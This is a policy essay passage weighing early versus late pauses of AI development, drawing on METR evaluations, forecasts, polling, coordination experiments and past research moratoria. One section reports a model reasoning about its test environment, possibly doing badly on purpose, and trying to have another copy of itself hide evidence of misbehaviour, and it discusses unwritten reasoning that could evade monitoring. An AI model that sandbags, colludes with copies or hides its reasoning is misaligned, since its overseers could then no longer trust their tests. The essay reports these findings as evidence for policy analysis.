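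The agents in the contest worked alone to speed up a program that people had already improved many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These results are unimpressive for systems that were supposedly close to automating AI research, but they are compatible with METR's later findings at Anthropic, because staff there used newer models as assistants. A test of independent work could therefore miss a large acceleration that comes from people and AI working together.

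Staff surveys can capture that kind of help, but they are easy to misread. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount if, for example, they still have to wait for experiments to finish.

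### Cheating and recognising tests

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it might lead governments to pause too soon. They might pause too late if a model recognised a test, expected a high score to lead to restrictions, and deliberately did badly. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but did not report that it had deliberately done badly. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

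METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misbehaviour, since the company would probably also notice something worse. But METR warned that a future model caught misbehaving much less often might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Testers who see less cheating would have to work out whether the model cheats less or hides it better.

One way to find out is to read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to make this reasoning look good. Such training could have taught the model to conceal its intentions. But models can also do some thinking without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, puts the length of task that Astra can complete with no written reasoning at roughly 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A model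 that can do that much unseen could probably also decide, without leaving a record, to behave differently during a test.

### Improvements that public tests miss

A model can become more dangerous after a developer has finished training and testing it. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought it hard to rule out that "post-training enhancements", such as better fine-tuning, new tools and better prompts for reasoning, could turn an existing model into a catastrophic risk. These enhancements cost much less than a new training run, and anyone who steals a model can apply them. A test result therefore describes the model together with the tools and instructions that the testers used. If a model tests at half the dangerous level and later improvements double its time horizon, it will reach that level without another large training run.

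Public tests also leave out models that only the developer can use. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In its technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, the company estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and said its figure was higher because it included the newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

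Both estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. METR warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the index could understate the effect of automating more of the research.

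Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version of its report. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the acceleration could help other developers speed up too. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A regulator deciding when to start a pause would need the private version.

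### How forecasts have turned out

AI has often improved faster than forecasters expected. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and AI experts how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

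The researchers who measured Astra's ability to work without written reasoning had made a forecast a few months earlier, using data up to April 2026. Their median prediction was that the leading model's horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably passed 7 minutes about two years early and may already have reached 30. The tests had become so easy for Astra that the researchers could estimate its horizon only as a wide range, but the whole range was above 7 minutes.

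METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the top of his range was at the bottom of METR's. An error of this size could ruin a plan to pause late. If a government expects models to reach the dangerous level in 24 months at the old pace, but progress is twice as fast, it has 12 months. Across METR's full range, it could have anywhere from 8 to 18 months.

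People also disagree about whether past forecasts were right. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. Mowshowitz thought METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam thought reality was falling further behind it. Mowshowitz was looking at how quickly a company's models improved, and Naam at the length of tasks AI could finish in real work. Both could be correct, in which case a forecast of one measure would be a poor guide to the other.

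Forecasts for the next few months have done better. After testing GPT-5, METR predicted that modest improvements to similar models were unlikely to create a serious risk of automated AI research or of AI systems copying themselves out of human control. A few months later, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the small improvement it had expected, with a time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). Forecasts like this might be enough for a company that could stop within weeks, but a treaty would need forecasts that reached years ahead.

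METR looked for anything that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of a major obstacle. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation.

### Signs that testers can follow progress

Attempts to predict capability levels have so far failed mostly by being imprecise. No single release has raised a model's time horizon from minutes to months. On METR's measure, the leading models' horizons rose from 4 minutes to 40 minutes, then 3 hours, then 12 hours over three years, and people who followed the results could see roughly what was coming. Even the unusually large step to Claude Opus 4.6 only doubled the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

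The Epoch Capabilities Index for public models has also risen fairly steadily since 2024. Because it combines many tests, it can still compare models after some of the tests have become too easy for them. When its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied on similarly broad evidence. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and would not allow OpenAI to fully automate AI research. Testers could still judge that a model was well below a capability level, even though they could not say how far below.

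Developers can also declare that a model has reached a level before they are sure. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. Anyone watching for the Critical level then had about seven months' notice that models were entering the range below it. That would have been enough time to start a pause that governments had already agreed on, but not to negotiate a new one.

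### The trigger proposed in 2023

In the 2023 debate, the anonymous researcher proposed pausing once a model passed 80 percent of the self-replication tasks with 80 percent reliability or, more cautiously, once it passed ten of the ARC Evals tasks. This proposal is specific enough to check against later models.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes ARC Evals' twelve tasks, which include setting up an open-source model on a new server and tricking a particular person into giving away a password. Ten out of twelve is 83 percent, so the supposedly safer rule required almost the same number of tasks. It was safer mainly if a single success counted as passing a task, because a model could then trigger the pause long before it could do the tasks reliably.

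A pause triggered when a model reaches 80 percent reliability on each step of a dangerous task is less cautious than it looks. If self-replication takes ten steps, a model at that level will complete all ten in only 11 percent of attempts, but if twenty copies try independently, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds. At 60 percent reliability, well short of that trigger, a single attempt works only 0.6 percent of the time, yet a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success. In practice, copies of a model tend to fail in the same places, and somebody might notice a thousand attempts, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

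The best models of 2023 could complete only the easiest of the twelve tasks. ARC Evals warned that this gave little assurance about the next generation, and that fine-tuning might make even existing models much more competent.

By 2025 the evidence was less clear. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files and keeping a copy running. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds on only about 7 percent of attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so these scores could reflect reliability far below 80 percent. The models had particular trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that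 the models were not yet a credible threat.

Models have since become much better at long software tasks, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Today's leading models would probably pass most of the original twelve tasks at least once. It is less clear whether they would reach 80 percent reliability on every part of self-replication that involves dealing with banks or suspicious people. The looser version of the trigger might therefore have started a pause in 2025 or early 2026, while the stricter version might still not have done so. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it still considered the risk of self-replication low. If METR was right, the looser trigger could have produced something close to an early pause.

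### How large a safety margin would have to be

A safety margin has to cover errors in measurement, improvements after the test, and progress while governments arrange the pause. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of L, the pause should start being arranged when they reach

L/(u × g × 2^(T/d))

where u is how many times longer the true horizon might be than the measured one, g is the possible gain after training, T is the time needed to arrange the pause, and d is the doubling time.

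For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's confidence interval was 5.5 times its central estimate, so u could be 5.5. Nobody has a good figure for g, but suppose it is 2, and that horizons double every four months. The earlier stopping-distance example put the danger at a month's work, or 160 hours. If Naam is right that benchmarks flatter AI, a model might need a much longer horizon on METR's tests before it could do a month of real work, perhaps 1,600 hours. The trigger would have to be:

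| Time to arrange the pause | Danger at 160 hours | Danger at 1,600 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.6 hours | 86 hours |
| 24 months | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |

A government that needed two years to negotiate a treaty should have started when models could do tasks that take a person 14 minutes, a level they passed between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024. Even if danger begins at the higher assumed level, GPT-5 had passed the point for starting negotiations by August 2025. With this much uncertainty, a plan to pause close to dangerous capability levels has to become a plan to pause early if it depends on a new treaty, and acting on it is already overdue.

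A pause that takes three months to arrange leaves more time to wait. If the dangerous level is 160 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 has already passed the trigger of 8.6 hours. If it is 1,600 hours, developers might still be some way from the trigger of 86 hours, but METR cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Someone would have to build much longer tests before this trigger could work.

In this example, uncertainty about the model adds about 14 months to the margin, while negotiating a treaty adds 24. Testing models on more long tasks and having access to unreleased models could reduce the first figure. Governments could reduce the second by agreeing in advance on the trigger and on what would happen when a model reached it.

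## Whether acting early uses up political will or builds it

Agreeing on a trigger in advance would itself take political will, which people who favour a late pause worry about using up too soon. They are right to worry if acting early depletes political will rather than building it.

### One pause or several

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described the worry that acting early uses up political will in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 exchange on the EA Forum. He had normally thought of people as having "limited chips to spend on pausing" and asked when it was best to use them. He tentatively preferred an international pause in two years to one now, because a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help solve the problems people wanted to work on during it.

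He was almost certainly answering Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about philosophy and AI. Dai asked why anyone should assume there could be only one pause. Like Katja Grace, Dai thought a first pause could make a second easier. It could also give developers time to build AI systems that would be safer and more useful during the next pause. But he accepted that if people had the willpower for only one short pause, it was unclear when to use it.

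Davidson then conceded that a pause today might make a later one more likely. He still thought the chips comparison was reasonable for anyone worried about irresponsible developers catching up, or about people alive now who might die waiting for AI's benefits, but neither concern is about political will. His political worry was that people would see nothing useful come out of an early pause and refuse a second one. He believed that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

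They also disagreed about the tenfold gain. Dai expected AI to be worst at subjects with slow or unclear feedback, such as philosophy and long-term strategy, which he thought mattered most. He thought AI might even set these subjects back by producing persuasive bad arguments. Davidson replied that philosophy needs only thinking, whereas science also has to wait for experiments, so AI might speed up philosophy more than science.

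### Influence that grows with use

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *AI coordination needs clear wins*, argued that using influence successfully builds more of it rather than using it up, because people who see the success start to regard the person responsible as able to get things done. He added that trying and failing has the opposite effect, so he advised starting with small, clear successes and working up to larger ones.

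Hubinger's essay, which supporters of an early pause often quote, is about cooperation between AI companies, and a worldwide pause is not a small first step. He defended responsible scaling policies in his 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*. His argument supports a series of modest agreements, ending in a conditional pause, at least as well as it supports an immediate stop.

One reader of *AI coordination needs clear wins* thought it left out a step. The reader argued that a campaigner who tries something bigger right after a success will probably fail, because powerful people have only just begun to listen and it takes time to win them over. On this view, influence grows, but slowly, so someone who needs a lot of it by a certain date has to start early.

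Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, rejected Carl Shulman's argument for waiting when a forum member put it to her, calling it "too galaxy-brained" (too clever to be sensible). She said there was no reliable way to time a request for a pause, and that a pause would become more popular as people grew familiar with it. She added that warning shots would help mainly if people had already heard that a pause could prevent such incidents. One critic answered that an early campaign might alienate people who would have supported a later pause, and that campaigners could ask now for a pause to begin at a stated trigger.

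Another participant thought that campaigning now might mostly prepare for a late pause, even if campaigners ask for an early one. On this view, governments are very unlikely to pause until AI becomes a much bigger political issue, and by then the critical period will probably be close. This is plausible if dangerous capabilities alarm the public, but less so if job losses or electricity bills do.

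Suppose a late pause does *k* times as much good as an early one. By a rough calculation, an early pause is still worth having unless it reduces the chance of a late one by more than 1/*k*. That limit is 10 percentage points with Davidson's tenfold gain and about 33 points with a threefold gain. Someone can therefore want an early pause even if they believe it uses up some political will.

Campaigning for an early pause is harder to justify than the pause itself, because most campaigns fail. Suppose a campaign has a 5 percent chance of success, a late pause is worth ten times as much as an early one, and an early pause would raise the chance of a late one by 20 points. The early pause is itself worth as much as another 10 points, so the campaign's expected benefit is 5 percent of 30 points, or 1.5 points. If failure would reduce the chance of a late pause by more than about 1.6 points, the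 campaign does more harm than good. If Elmore is right that even an unsuccessful campaign makes a pause more familiar, failure does no such harm. The effect of failure matters at least as much as the effect of success, but the two sides have said much less about it.

### What happens to presidents who win

Hubinger's main evidence came from US presidents. He called it fairly well established that success in Congress brings a president more success, higher approval, and long-term gains for the president's party, but the research is less settled than he suggested.

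*Presidential Approval and Legislative Success* (Canes-Wrone and de Marchi, 2002) notes that earlier studies disagreed on whether popularity helps a president in Congress, and finds that it does, but only on issues that are both complex and important to voters. A pause would be complex, so a president could expect popularity to help only if voters also cared about the issue.

Winning also may not make a president popular. Political Wire's *Will Biden Get a Bounce from Legislative Success?* (2022) quotes a column by the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who wrote that voters do not judge presidents by how many of their proposals pass. Political Wire's *Losing by Winning* (2025) cites an Axios report that most Americans were unimpressed by the large tax cuts and several other victories early in Donald Trump's second term, and that independents in particular were indifferent or put off.

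A legislative win can also hurt the president's party. Democrats passed Barack Obama's health care law in March 2010 and lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives that November. *One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) found that Democrats who had voted for the law did worse because voters saw those members' views as further from their own. The paper's simulations suggested that the law might have been the reason the party lost its majority.

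The Affordable Care Act survived even though its sponsors lost a great deal of influence. Republicans spent most of the first half of 2017 trying to repeal it and failed. Similarly, if an early pause created an inspection system that later governments kept, it could make a second pause easier even if voters punished the politicians responsible for the first.

*Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy* (Frances Lee, 2026) compares Trump's two terms. In 2017, Republicans had 241 House seats but passed almost none of his programme in six months. In 2025, they had only 220 seats and his approval rating averaged just 3.3 points higher, but within six months they passed a 940-page law containing his entire domestic agenda.

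Lee attributed the difference mainly to Trump's power over his own party. Trump had lost in the districts of 23 House Republicans in 2016 but only three in 2024. Republican leaders in Congress owed him more, and his threats to support challengers against disloyal members had become more credible, since many who opposed him had lost their nominations or retired. This last point supports Hubinger, because Trump's reputation grew out of earlier fights. But the 2017 failure had not permanently weakened him, so losing may do less lasting damage than Hubinger feared.

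The Republicans also went against Hubinger's advice about small wins. Senate leaders wanted to pass the programme in at least two bills. Speaker Mike Johnson insisted on one because he thought some parts would never pass if Congress split it up. He apparently expected members' willingness to run out after the first vote, much as Davidson feared that people's willingness to pause would run out.

Saving influence for later is also risky. Bennister, 't Hart and Worthy (2015) described a leader's authority as something that grows, gets used and inevitably declines. A president who saves it for a late pause may be out of office, or too weak to act, when the time comes. Campaigners can outlast a president, but they depend on whoever is in power when they need a decision.

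### Being right instead of winning

*Political Capital* (Gratton, Holden and Lee, 2019) presents an economic model of when a leader should spend influence. The leader can argue against what an organisation, such as a company board or the US Congress, would otherwise do. This default choice is right with probability π, which is more than half. The leader receives private information that is correct with probability σ, and can spend an amount *c* of political capital to try to change the decision. Leaders with more capital are more likely to succeed.

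Later, everyone learns which choice was right. If the leader was right to object, the leader gains *b*, and otherwise loses *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. The leader's capital therefore changes by *b* − *c* or −*b* − *c* in total. This happens whether or not the organisation follows the leader's advice, unlike in Hubinger's account, where people gain influence by getting their way.

If *p* is the chance that an objecting leader is right, the expected change in capital is

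(2*p* − 1)*b* − *c*

Suppose the default is right 70 percent of the time, the leader's information is 80 percent accurate, and *b* is twice *c*. By Bayes' rule, *p* is 63 percent, and the leader can expect to lose about half of the capital spent. If the information is 95 percent accurate, *p* rises to 89 percent, and the leader can expect to recover all of the capital and gain about half as much again.

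Both accounts of political will can be correct, for different leaders. Gratton and colleagues called leaders "strong" if their information was good enough that they could object to everything they disagreed with and expect their power to grow. "Loud" leaders also object to everything they disagree with, but they are wrong too often and their power declines. "Patient" leaders have poorer information and save their capital for the issues that matter most to them, but they can still expect to lose power when they act.

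Someone who wants to save political capital for a late pause resembles a patient leader. Under the model, waiting makes sense if the later decision matters more and the leader is unsure that a pause now would be right. The model also suggests that leaders with little capital should be careful, because one mistake could leave them with no influence. A small campaign group might be in that position, although it may have little influence to lose.

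The model also shows why an early pause with no visible result could leave the leader with less influence. Its equations assume that everyone finds out who was right. After a pause with no disaster, nobody would know, so the leader would lose *c* and gain nothing. If events have only some chance of settling the question, even the leader with 95 percent accurate information can expect to gain influence only if that chance is above 64 percent. The leader would fare even worse if people took the lack of a disaster as proof that the leader was wrong.

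A government could make this less likely by saying beforehand what the pause should achieve, such as a working system for inspecting data centres or a test that catches a known kind of deception. People could then check whether the pause had achieved it. Gratton and colleagues also noted that some organisations reward success more than they punish failure, and others do the reverse. Where mistakes attract most of the attention, leaders will be slower to act on uncertain evidence. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real leaders, but campaigners for an early pause would be wise to meet the condition it identifies.

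### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly, and have said so since the first calls for a pause. The research group Rethink Priorities, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute have all asked about it:

| Survey of Americans | Approximate sample | Question | In favour of caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
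| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,400 adults | Pause some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,000 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,100 adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Develop superhuman AI only once it is proven safe, or never | 64% | 5% for continuing fast, unregulated development |

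These figures do not show a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. The lowest support was for an actual pause, and the highest was for keeping rules. Wording matters even when the questions are similar. Rethink Priorities got a lower result than the 58 to 61 percent YouGov had found that month, and attributed the difference to its own question being more neutral. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both wanted tighter controls, so their wording needs careful reading, but Gallup found a similarly large majority for caution.

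In Pew Research Center surveys, 37 percent of Americans in 2021 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. This gives a rough test of Hubinger's caveat, because the 2023 open letter was a very public request for a pause, and it failed. Public concern was almost as high two years later, and tens of thousands of people then signed a call for something much stronger. The letter did not turn the public against caution, but it may still have done harm that polls cannot measure, for instance by making officials less willing to listen.

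### How much people care

People can support a pause without caring enough to vote on it. A yes-or-no poll question about a pause counts someone who had never thought about it before the same as a committed campaigner. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 which of five dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, only 4 percent chose AI, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war, though people have heard far more about AI since then.

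The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the campaigns against new data centres. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. What people do is better evidence of how much they care than what they tell pollsters. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

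This is a large effect for a movement with no national agreement behind it. But according to the post, residents were mostly protesting about water and power bills, noise and spoiled landscapes. They might lose interest in a national pause if a company built its data centre elsewhere or paid their electricity bills. Their support could help start an early pause, but it might not last until the dangerous period or extend to a ban on training in existing data centres.

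Polls are also a weak guide to what a government would do. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. Ordinary citizens' views had almost no separate influence after accounting for those of wealthy people and organised interest groups. Critics have pointed out that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate, but it is still clear that policy is hard to change.

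That difficulty would make a pause harder to start but easier to keep going, because continuing it would have become the default. A government might therefore need much more political will to start a pause than to maintain it, which Davidson's comparison with chips leaves out. Supporters of an early pause can see this as an advantage, but for Matthew Barnett, who worried that a pause would be hard to end, it is part of the danger.

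A national poll can't show whether China would agree to a pause, or whether an American president would accept the risk that China would cheat. People can also tell a pollster they support a pause without giving anything up. Pollsters could get more useful answers by asking the same people every few months whether they would accept a pause that delayed a cancer treatment by a year or lowered the value of their pension, and whether a six-month pause would make them more or less willing to have another.

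### False alarms and tired publics

Research on disasters offers some evidence about what happens when people act on a warning and the danger does not arrive. In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he warned them again, they were less afraid.

Something similar may happen with tornado warnings. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, but the proportion varies by area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings were false alarms. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

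Research on hurricane evacuations found a different result. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter studied people on the American coast who had been ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which had largely missed them. The earlier false alarm had little effect on whether they left the second time. Many considered other information besides the official order, including their own judgement of the storm. People may forgive a false alarm if they can see why the authorities were worried.

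The same might be true of AI, but a dangerous capability is much harder to see than a storm on a map. The safety margins calculated earlier also make false alarms more likely. A trigger set low enough to leave two years for negotiations would go off when models could do only short tasks, and developers could point to many harmless models above it. Describing the trigger from the start as the point to begin talks or inspections could reduce the damage from false alarms, since people would be less likely to take it as a prediction of immediate disaster.

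People may also tire of a pause once it begins. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, examined COVID restrictions in 152 countries and found that strict lockdowns reduced deaths much less after about four months, apparently in part because people stopped obeying the limits on movement.

People did not tire of every measure, however. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) tracked behaviour in 14 countries. People gradually kept less distance from one another, but more of them wore masks. Distancing was hard and unpleasant every day, whereas wearing a mask took little effort and could become a habit.

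Lockdowns are an imperfect guide, because nearly everyone had to live with them. During an AI pause, most people could keep using existing systems, and the immediate losses would fall mainly on AI companies, their employees and their investors. Fatigue would probably show up first as lobbying and attempts to evade the rules. Light requirements, such as reporting large training runs and letting inspectors count chips, might become routine, as masks did, while a ban on training would become harder to maintain as the potential profits grew. A government could introduce the light requirements early without using up much patience.

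### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Even if every government wanted to avoid catastrophe, each might hope that the others would do most of the pausing. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put volunteers into groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group contributed too few.

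In one version, the players knew they needed exactly 150 chips. If everybody contributed 15, it cost each player €6 and saved them €15. Once the others had done their share, a player who held back a single €1 chip would save 95 cents but lose €15, so nobody had a reason to cheat. Players could make non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand, and most groups reached 150.

In another version, the computer picked the threshold at random from between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction was worth 15 cents to the person who contributed the chip, on top of the usual 5 cents, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. The group would therefore do best if everybody contributed everything, but each player would do better by letting others pay. Cooperation collapsed, and the groups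 almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did far less harm than uncertainty about the threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tried narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). If the range is *w* chips wide, a €1 chip is worth contributing when

15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that *w* can be at most about 16. Players should be able to cooperate if the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155, but not if it is between 140 and 160. The experiments showed a similar divide. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, so reducing the uncertainty a little would achieve nothing unless it brought a group across the line.

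If this carries over to AI, a late pause has a serious problem because nobody knows where the dangerous capability level is, so each developer can tell itself that one more training run is unlikely to cause a disaster. Supporters of waiting could reply that better evidence will narrow the range of possible danger thresholds and make cooperation easier later. The range would have to narrow enough before anyone crossed the threshold.

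The result also depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an extra chip would be worth €1.55 even in the widest range, so it would pay to contribute. Government leaders who believed that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including them, might cooperate even without knowing where the threshold was. Leaders who doubted the danger, or expected to gain a decisive advantage by going first, would not. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore matter more than finding the exact threshold.

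States and AI companies differ from the players in other ways. Only a few of them can build the most advanced systems, and they are far from equal. They deal with each other repeatedly, and they can inspect one another, impose penalties and refuse to sell chips, while the volunteers could only make promises. The players also all accepted that the threshold existed, which some states and companies may not. A treaty could replace the unknown threshold with an agreed one, such as a limit on computing power, and punish anyone who crossed it. The limit would have to be well below the range of plausible danger, which again means acting early.

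Acting early may also help the participants trust one another. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2015), Dannenberg and others had groups play a related game over several rounds. Groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They did worse when they knew only how likely each possible threshold was, and worst when they did not know even the probabilities. The last case is closest to the situation with AI. Groups coped better with the uncertainty when players committed early and credibly.

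## What past moratoria on research and weapons show

Volunteers playing for a few euros can only hint at what governments would do. Since the 1950s, scientists and governments have several times stopped work that they considered dangerous:

| Stop | First serious alarm | Stop began | Months between | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | March 1954 | November 1958 | 56 | Fallout had made islanders and a fishing crew ill |
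| Some gene-splicing experiments | June 1973 | July 1974 | 13 | None known |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | June 1974 | July 1989 | 181 | A hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| Experiments on H5N1 bird flu | September 2011 | January 2012 | 4 | None known |
| US funding for some virus experiments | June 2014 | October 2014 | 4 | Laboratory staff possibly exposed to anthrax |
| US funding for a wider range of such experiments | March 2020 | May 2025 | 62 | Millions of COVID deaths, from a disputed cause |

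Which event counts as the first alarm is partly a matter of judgement, but the three quickest stops each needed only a group of scientists or a single government. The two stops that needed rival or competing countries to act together took longer, one almost five years and the other about fifteen.

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. At a conference in June 1973, some of them worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment of this kind. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One type gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic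 resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

This was an early pause, since nobody had been hurt and nobody knew whether the danger was real. It lasted seven months, and Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. For some work, the rules also required researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The attendees agreed to keep postponing a few experiments.

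The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were small. The guidelines have lasted half a century, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing them with a policy for all biological hazards.

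These scientists had little to lose by stopping. No company yet sold products made with the technique, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. The signatories also worked in the field, so they were asking colleagues to join a pause they were observing themselves.

### Two pauses in virus research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 both men and 37 other flu researchers began a voluntary pause on such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new rules for H5N1 research the month after the pause ended.

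The dangerous viruses already existed by the time this pause began, and both teams published their results while it was in force. The pause also lasted six times as long as planned, which gives some support to Matthew Barnett's fear that an AI pause could last longer than its planners intend. But the pause on virus research did not make the researchers much more cautious. In August 2013, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu.

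The US government's special rules at first covered only influenza. Evans and Muldoon (2021) describe how this changed after a series of laboratory scares in 2014. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and in July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the government stopped funding experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, known as "gain-of-function" research. Neither accident had involved such research, so the scares led the government to act on a related danger that people were already worried about.

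Officials spent the next three years commissioning a risk assessment and writing new rules. They lifted the pause in 2017 and instead required the health department to weigh the risks and benefits of such experiments (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021). People investigating the origins of COVID later found weaknesses in the government's oversight. This resembles Holden Karnofsky's worry that an AI pause could end when governments accept inadequate safety measures.

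The 2014 pause also covered some useful work. Evans and Muldoon give the example of a MERS strain that can infect mice, which normally resist the virus, so that researchers can use them to study the human disease. NIH exempted several MERS projects within a few months.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Rival governments had much more at stake when they stopped testing nuclear weapons. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next month, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

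The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not stop testing nuclear weapons until November 1958, when all three already had hydrogen bombs. Experts from both sides of the Cold War had met that summer to work out how to detect secret tests. Because the three governments expected a moratorium, they hurried to finish their tests before it began. They carried out more than 100 in 1958, about twice as many as the year before. An AI pause whose start date is announced in advance could cause a similar rush to train models.

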